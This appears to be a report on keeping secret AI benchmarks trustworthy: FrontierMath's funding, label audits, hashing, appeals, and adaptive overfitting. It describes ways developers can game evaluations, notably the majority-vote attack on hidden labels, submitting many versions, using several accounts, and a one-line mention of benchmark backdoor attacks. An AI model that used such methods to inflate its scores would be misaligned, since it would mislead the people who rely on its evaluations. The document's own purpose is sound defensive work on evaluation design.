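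Besiroglu had also pointed to a holdout set, a group of problems OpenAI hadn't seen, as a way to verify scores independently. But the forum user bruce recounts that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then said the set was still in development. According to Search Engine Journal's Roger Montti, Glazer explained that Epoch was picking the problems at random from a larger batch of new ones. In the final arrangement, OpenAI would receive the set's 50 questions but not their solutions. A set of this size can expose gross cheating but not a small advantage, because the score of a model that solves 25% of 50 problems has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

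An OpenAI employee replied that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. By this account, which bruce also quotes, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. Epoch had not run the test behind OpenAI's 25.2% score. Glazer believed the score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. None of these accounts offers evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch AI attributes differences between its results and OpenAI's to some combination of better software around the model, more computing, and a different subset of problems.

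A company that promises not to train on a test can still raise its score if it holds the questions and answers. It can test dozens of versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest.

OpenAI's ownership of the problems may matter even more than its funding. Epoch can test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI, which set the record, could therefore block an outside audit.

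NIST doesn't sell models, so it has less reason to favour one, but its contractors and partners might. Before handing over a dataset, a data provider can ask the custodian:

- Who pays for the programme, and has any model provider contributed money, computing or free use of its models?
- Which people and companies have seen the test items or labels, and who has a right to see them later?
- Does any contract stop the custodian from telling data providers about a funder or partner?
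- Have model providers promised in writing not to train on the data, and does the promise also cover choosing between versions of a model?
- If the custodian relies on held-back items, do they exist yet, and how many are there?

A clause that forbids NIST to show the images to anyone without the data provider's consent would also let the provider block an audit of its labels. In the agreement, the provider could consent in advance to access for a small number of independent reviewers who sign confidentiality terms.

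### When the contributor has something to gain

A data provider knows its dataset better than anyone else, and it may sell software for the kind of work being tested. It could choose a task that its product does well and ask for a metric that ignores the product's usual mistakes. If it also used the product to draft the labels, the product would score highly even where it is wrong, because the labels would contain the same errors.

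A subtler way to bias a test is to choose which images it includes. Suppose a company's product A and a rival model B each read 800 of 1,000 images correctly. Both are right on 640, only A is right on 160, only B on another 160, and both fail on 40. The company removes 80 of the images that only B reads correctly, calling them ambiguous. A now scores 800 out of 920, or 87%, and B scores 720 out of 920, or 78%. Every remaining label is correct, but removing 8% of the images has turned a tie into a lead of nearly 9 points for A.

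The company doesn't have to intend this. Its staff may honestly find an image ambiguous because their own software struggles with it, or because their labelling habits differ from the rest of the field. Choosing items because particular models fail on them also distorts a comparison. Wohnig and colleagues object that *Humanity's Last Exam* penalised the five models its organisers used to filter questions and gave any later model an artificial advantage.

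The custodian can guard against selection by the provider by asking for the full collection, including the rejected images, and drawing the test sample itself. If the collection is too large, an independent specialist can check a random sample of the rejected images to judge whether the stated reasons for rejecting them are sound. This is quick when the provider has kept a record of exclusions, as careful providers do anyway.

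Cruz and Aji propose a stricter rule, borrowed from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar contests, where people who write problems may not train students. Someone who contributes a task could not submit a model in the same round. Alternatively, they would allow both under a strict firewall and clear rules on conflicts of interest. For AITE, a complete ban might deprive NIST of some of its best data, since many organisations with large labelled collections also build models. Excluding a contributor's models only from the ranking on its own data would lose less of this data, but it wouldn't stop the contributor from hurting a particular rival, so the selection checks are still necessary.

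Research in 2026 also considers deliberately harmful contributions to benchmarks, including Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

### Checking the labels in confidence

The reviewers should be specialists in the subject who don't work for the custodian, the data provider or any company with a model in the test. They can examine the items on the custodian's computers, so no copy leaves the building. In their public report, they can disclose their own interests and give the number of items they examined and the number and kinds of errors they found, without describing any image.

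The custodian can draw a random sample, hide the existing labels, and have the reviewers answer from the same material the models receive. Where a reviewer disagrees with the label, a second reviewer chooses between the two answers without knowing where each came from. Some disagreements will come from ambiguous questions with no single right answer, and the report should count these separately. The 18% and 25% from *Humanity's Last Exam* show how much the counting rule can change the result.

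AI models can help find suspicious items, as they did for FrontierMath. The custodian needs to run these checks under the same secrecy as the test. It also needs the random sample, because the items the models flag can't provide an error rate for the whole dataset.

Published examples give outsiders a small view of the test. Epoch has released 12 FrontierMath problems and bases its main scores only on the private ones, so anyone can study the format and the style of the answers without affecting the results. But 12 examples are too few to judge the test's accuracy well. Even if a custodian picked them at random and all were flawless, the error rate in the full set could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If the custodian picked its best examples, they couldn't be used to estimate the error rate at all.

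### What five errors in a hundred do to a ranking

Suppose reviewers relabel 100 random trials out of 3,000 and confirm 5 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but a sample of 100 is small. A standard formula for such cases, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, or from about 65 to 335 wrong labels in the whole test. If the reviewers had checked 400 trials and found 20 errors, it would run from 3.3% to 7.6%.

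Suppose these are the 3,000 yes-or-no trials from the earlier paired comparison, in which model A scored 84% and model B 82%, a lead of 60 trials. If both models match the wrong labels equally often, correcting the labels doesn't change the gap. But A may have learned the same habits as the people or software that made the labels. Suppose 150 labels are wrong, and A matches 90 of them and B matches 60. Before the correction, A leads by 30 on these trials. After it, B is right on 90 of them and A on 60, so B leads by 30. This 60-trial change leaves the two models tied on the whole test.

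With the same pattern of agreement, the result depends heavily on where in the interval the true error rate lies:

| Wrong labels in the test | Result after correction |
|---:|---|
| 2.2% | A leads by 1.1 points |
| 5% | A tie |
| 11.2% | B leads by 2.5 points |

The usual confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores treats every label as correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about the labels. A difference can be statistically significant and still result from labeling errors.

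Something similar happened with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but after Vendrow and colleagues corrected it, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. FrontierMath's ranking changed little after far more corrections, so a high rate of faulty questions doesn't necessarily reorder the models. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when the models get nearly everything right, because faulty questions can then account for most of their apparent mistakes.

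Reviewers can settle which model is better by relabelling only the trials on which the two models disagreed. On a yes-or-no task, a wrong label affects the gap between the models' scores only if they gave different answers. Models A and B disagreed on 240 of the 3,000 trials, which one expert can relabel in 12 hours at three minutes each. The custodian should mix in some trials on which the models agreed, and hide the models' answers, so that reviewers can't guess which model a label would favour. Correcting either model's absolute score still requires the random sample.

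### Fixing the version and hearing complaints

A custodian that can change a secret dataset unnoticed could drop the items that a favoured model gets wrong. To rule this out, Cruz and Aji suggest publishing a cryptographic hash of the encrypted test archive before testing any model. An auditor who later receives the archive can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed a label.

An archive's hash is useful only to someone who can see the whole archive. If the custodian also publishes a hash for each trial, outsiders can check a few revealed trials without seeing the rest. Wohnig and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which test authors commit to hashes of the questions and answers, then later reveal a random subset for others to check. Each trial's hash should include a long random number that stays secret until the trial is revealed. Otherwise, someone who had obtained an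 image could hash it with "yes" and with "no" and see which result matched the published hash.

Hashes can't show that a label is right, and an honest custodian will sometimes need to correct a label. The corrected dataset then needs a new version number, a new hash and a public reason for the change. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one case the grading program was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. In the other Epoch had to correct the question, and reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. That saved work, but a weaker model that could solve the corrected problem got no credit for it, and in a private set of 48 problems each one is worth about 2 percentage points. Cruz and Aji recommend rerunning every submission after fixing a scoring bug. A custodian that doesn't could at least mark the scores it hasn't updated.

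Reviewers and custodians should declare their interests alongside the results. Epoch AI states beside its Grok 4 scores that the model's developer, xAI, paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits. It also says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes results regardless of how a model performs. Readers can still worry about the payment, but they have the kind of disclosure that FrontierMath's contributors lacked in 2024.

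Model providers need a way to challenge a score too. Wohnig and colleagues note that AI tests, unlike important human exams, lack an appeals process. A company can't identify a faulty image it has never seen, but it can question how the custodian ran the test. For example, Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, but connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked such problems as wrong because it was short of time. If Epoch had not disclosed this, xAI could not have known whether the model or the connection had failed.

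If a company appeals its result, the custodian could give it a log, with the test content removed, showing whether the model answered, refused, ran out of time or broke the required format on each trial. If the company suspects wrong labels, an independent reviewer can relabel a sample of the trials marked wrong and report only how many of the model's answers were correct. Any correction must apply to every model, or companies that complain will gain an advantage. The custodian should also limit each company to perhaps one appeal per round, since a company that could ask about many small groups of trials would gradually learn the answers.

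## Reusing, renewing and retiring secret test data

A hidden test can become less reliable with reuse even if no image leaks. A developer that submits many versions of its model and keeps the one with the best published score is choosing partly for skill and partly for luck on those particular images, and the luck won't carry over to new ones.

Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model to a test with 641 trials, the size of AITE's quantum test, scored by accuracy. Suppose also that every version would read 80% of such images correctly in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 641), or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version would score about 83%. The extra 3 points would come from about 19 lucky trials.

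The same calculation gives the average excess, in percentage points, for other cases:

| Versions submitted | 641 trials | 3,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of luck. If the results of any two versions have a correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation among five variants of a small Qwen model. It was 0.40 on a set of school mathematics problems and 0.94 on a broad set of exam questions, which would reduce the 3-point excess to 2.3 and 0.7 points respectively. Outsiders usually can't make this correction because they don't know how many versions a company discarded or how similar those versions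 were.

A developer can do more damage by using each score to build the next version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept is slightly better than chance on those trials, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 200 random submissions to a 641-trial test, the combined answers would score about 62% but would still be right only half the time on new images.

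The attacker doesn't need to see the images, because a submitted program could calculate its random answers from the image files. A custodian would probably notice 200 programs that only guess. But a company that keeps only the small changes that raise its score is doing a milder version of the same thing.

### The reusable holdout

Researchers have designed ways to report scores that reveal less about the hidden data. One is the reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed from techniques for protecting people's privacy in statistics. It also needs some data that the developer can see, such as published practice images. For each model, the custodian follows these steps:

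1. It compares the model's average score on the hidden data with its score on the visible data.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns only the score on the visible data. The developer learns that the two scores are close, and almost nothing else.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
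4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data with random labels, where no program could be right more than half the time in the long run. They picked 500 of 10,000 variables that seemed to predict the label, using an ordinary holdout set to confirm each choice. The resulting program scored over 63% on that holdout set. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points.

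The guarantee assumes that the hidden trials are independent draws from the population of interest and that each trial's score lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than B models have overfitted the visible data by more than τ/2. The number of hidden trials has to grow in proportion to

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

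where m is the number of models and B is the budget. Because m appears only inside logarithms, a large enough test could in theory serve an enormous number of models.

Expert datasets are far too small for this guarantee. For 20 models, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 1, the constants in the proof require about 4.5 million trials. If the developer had fixed all 20 models before seeing any scores, a standard bound would require about 1,340. Dwork and colleagues don't intend their constants for direct use, and chose looser settings for their own experiment. Also, if a laboratory's practice images are easier than its hidden ones, even models that haven't overfitted will show a large difference and use up the budget.

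### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, is easier to apply. It works with a loss, where lower is better. The custodian remembers the participant's best published loss, L_best, and chooses a step size η. When a new model has a loss L_new on the hidden data, the rule is:

- If L_new < L_best − η, publish L_new, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish L_best again.

A developer whose change brings a tiny improvement learns only that it wasn't large enough. The Ladder also assumes independent trials and a loss with a limited range. For k submissions and n trials, the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses. This bound doesn't cover the other submissions.

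This guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 20 submissions, 95% confidence and the most favourable step size, the theorem ensures only that the published best score is within about 36 points of the true value on 641 trials, or 14 points on 10,000. These are worst-case limits, and the bias was small in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack.

They also offer a version that calculates the step size from the data as s/√n, where n is the number of trials and s is the standard deviation of the trial-by-trial differences between the new model and the previous best. If the two models disagree on 10% of 641 trials, the new model must beat the previous best by about 1.25 points before the custodian publishes its score.

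The Ladder can't remove the kind of luck in the 20-version example. Blum and Hardt prove that, in the worst case, any method of scoring k models on n trials has an error of order at least √(log k / n), even if the participant fixed all the models in advance. The Ladder mainly prevents the much faster growth in error, of order √(k/n), that the majority-vote attack can cause.

A participant can also get around the rule by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of trials sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A custodian therefore needs to apply the Ladder to each company as a single participant, together with its subsidiaries and contractors.

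Neither method fits AITE neatly. With the printed costs, the public safety score can range from 0 to 1,981. A tolerance of 5% of that range would be about 99, far more than the score of 1 that a program gets if it never reports an event. The Ladder withholds scores that don't beat the previous best, but NIST posts results for all submitted systems. A custodian could apply the Ladder to repeated versions from one company and give the data provider all the scores in confidence.

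### How much overfitting happens in practice

Older evidence from machine learning contests is reassuring. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. Kaggle scored 1,785 valid submissions on 3,600 test examples for the public leaderboard and kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading teams did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder.

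In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All the models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the new images were harder and that years of reusing the original test sets had done little harm.

These results come from a time when most participants trained a model for one task and companies had less to gain from a high rank. A later comparison for language models was less reassuring. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems in the style of the benchmark GSM8K, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%, according to Cruz and Aji. However, GSM8K is public, so leaked questions may explain more of that drop than repeated scoring does.

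The best-known recent dispute is about Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could see the private results and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points.

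Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097. Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but anyone can check the argument about selection without trusting them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the site, disputes the size of the effect and objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes come in. LMArena also correctly notes that the two identical copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error, but a company that can choose between two such ratings will publish the higher one.

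LMArena's strongest defence is that new users keep asking new questions, so a model rated too highly by chance should drift back towards its real level. This doesn't apply to a fixed secret dataset like AITE's, where a model that does well by chance on the 641 images will have the same advantage when it is tested on them again next year.

LMArena, now called Arena, still lets companies test several versions of a model before release. Since at least September 2025, its *Leaderboard Policy* has marked the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model gets enough new votes after release. The April 2026 version keeps this rule and also states that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. A custodian with a fixed dataset could do something similar by marking a score as preliminary until the model has also been tested on a set of unused images.

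On many leaderboards, hidden selection is a secondary problem because the leads are already too small to show reliably which model is better. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even before allowing for discarded versions.

### Ways to slow the wear

NIST's road map for AITE contains no limit on submissions, no plan for renewing tests and no rule for retiring them. A data provider can propose its own plan, which would probably combine some of these:

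| Plan | How it protects the test | When the contributor can publish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission limit | Each company gets fewer scores to choose from | When the test retires | A rule for who counts as one company |
| Rolling replacement | Old items leave before developers have fitted them closely | In stages | A steady supply of new items |
| Sealed exam | Every model takes the test once, in the same round | Soon after the round | A whole new test for each round |
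| Private seed | A program makes new items for each round | The method from the start, the items later | Software that can calculate the right answers |

Limiting submissions doesn't use up any test data. Singh and colleagues suggest letting each company test at most three versions at once and publishing every score permanently. In the example with 641 trials, going from 20 versions to 3 would cut the average excess from 3 points to 1.3. The limit should cover a whole year, because a company could otherwise test three more versions the next month.

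PeerBench, a prototype platform by Wohnig and colleagues, keeps a pool of live tests that it replaces on a rolling basis. Each model takes each test once. As new tests come in, the platform retires tests that reviewers rated worthless or, if there are none, the oldest tests. It then publishes each retired test with its reviews, scores and the models' answers. A new model's first score is provisional, because its developer may have seen the live tests when an earlier model took them. The score becomes fair once the platform has retired all those tests.

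This works well for short questions that many people can write, but it is demanding for a laboratory. The collection in the earlier example has 50 images from each of 40 devices, with 30 devices in the secret test and 6 held back. If the laboratory replaced a fifth of the test each year, its reserve would last one year. After that, it would need 6 new devices a year and, at the earlier rate of $10 per image, $3,000 a year for labels. The custodian could still compare models tested two years apart by using the 900 images common to both tests.

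Cruz and Aji's "LLM Olympiad" would use each test only once. Developers would submit their models or commit to a fixed version before anyone outside the organising committee knew what kinds of task to expect. The organisers would run all the models under the same rules, then release the tasks and scoring code. A team could still choose among many versions of its model beforehand, but it couldn't use scores from the test to choose. Contributors would get public credit and a citable dataset.

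The proposal is untested, although CASP has worked in much the same way for three decades. The proposal's drawback for costly data is that one round uses up the whole dataset. The contributor learns which models were best that month, and later models may be trained on the released images. That could still suit a doctoral student who has to publish soon, or a laboratory that needs to choose a model only once.

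A program that generates test items from a secret starting number, called a seed, can supply a practically unlimited number of new ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) presents 41 kinds of engineering task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. Its program uses the seed to change the numbers in a public example. It accepts the new case only if a reference solver can solve it, the scoring program confirms the solution, and no small change to the solution scores higher. Anyone can inspect the program, but only someone with the seed knows the actual cases. The operator publishes only summary results, because a model's answer to a hidden case could reveal the solution.

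Few expert datasets can use this method. A program can't measure a new device or sequence a new patient. It could simulate quantum-dot diagrams, but models can rank differently on simulated diagrams than on real ones. If the generator is public, a developer can also run it with new seeds to make as much practice material as it wants, so a high score may show only that the model has learned the generator's template.

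For data that nobody can regenerate, the best plan is probably a strict submission limit, with one model version per company in each yearly round and every score published. If the test has to last many years, the laboratory can divide it into blocks and release each block after use, but scores on smaller blocks are less precise. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±2 points on 1,500 independent images, and about ±3.5 points on each block if they are split into three blocks of 500. A laboratory with only a few hundred images should keep them together and accept a shorter life for the test.

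### When to retire a dataset

The clearest reason to retire a test is that its images or answers have become public. The custodian should also investigate when one company's models suddenly improve on the test but not on similar tasks. The cause could be a leak, overfitting to the test, or legitimate training on similar data.

A reserve of unused images can help tell these apart. The custodian runs old and new models on the reserve and compares their scores with those on the main test. If the old models do equally well on both but the newest score 8 points lower on the reserve, a harder reserve probably doesn't explain the drop. Small gaps mean little, because with 1,500 images in the main test, 300 in the reserve and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on one model's gap is about 5 points, and more if images from the same device are alike. After running a hosted model on the reserve,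 the custodian should count those images as used too.

A test can also become too easy, with further gains meaning little once the best models score about as high as the quality of the labels allows. Before retiring such a test, the custodian can have experts check the trials that every model gets wrong, since correcting a few labels is much cheaper than collecting a new dataset. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, examining the failures shared by all the models exposed a fault in a scoring program.

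A dataset can outlive its purpose when the work it represents changes. For example, a laboratory that buys a new microscope will learn little from scores on images from the old one. A dataset has also outlived its purpose if the differences between leading models no longer affect anyone's choice of model, or if nobody who understands the labels is available to answer questions about them.

After retirement, and subject to the agreement's terms on deletion and withdrawal, the contributor can publish the labelled images and the record of excluded items. If the custodian and model providers agree, it can also publish each model's answers. Other researchers can then look for labelling errors and check the old scores, and the laboratory can earn the citations it had to postpone. Wohnig and colleagues suggest using retired questions as practice material, which would help developers prepare for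 the next version without seeing it. The custodian should close the old leaderboard on the day of release, because later models may have trained on the answers.

A company may prefer to sell the retired dataset for training, and a hospital may be able to share patient scans only through an archive with controlled access. If the images never leaked and the contributor doesn't need to publish yet, it could also keep them secret and ask a harder question about them. Engineers who once asked a model how many quantum dots an image shows could ask which voltage to change next, which would require new labels but no new measurements.
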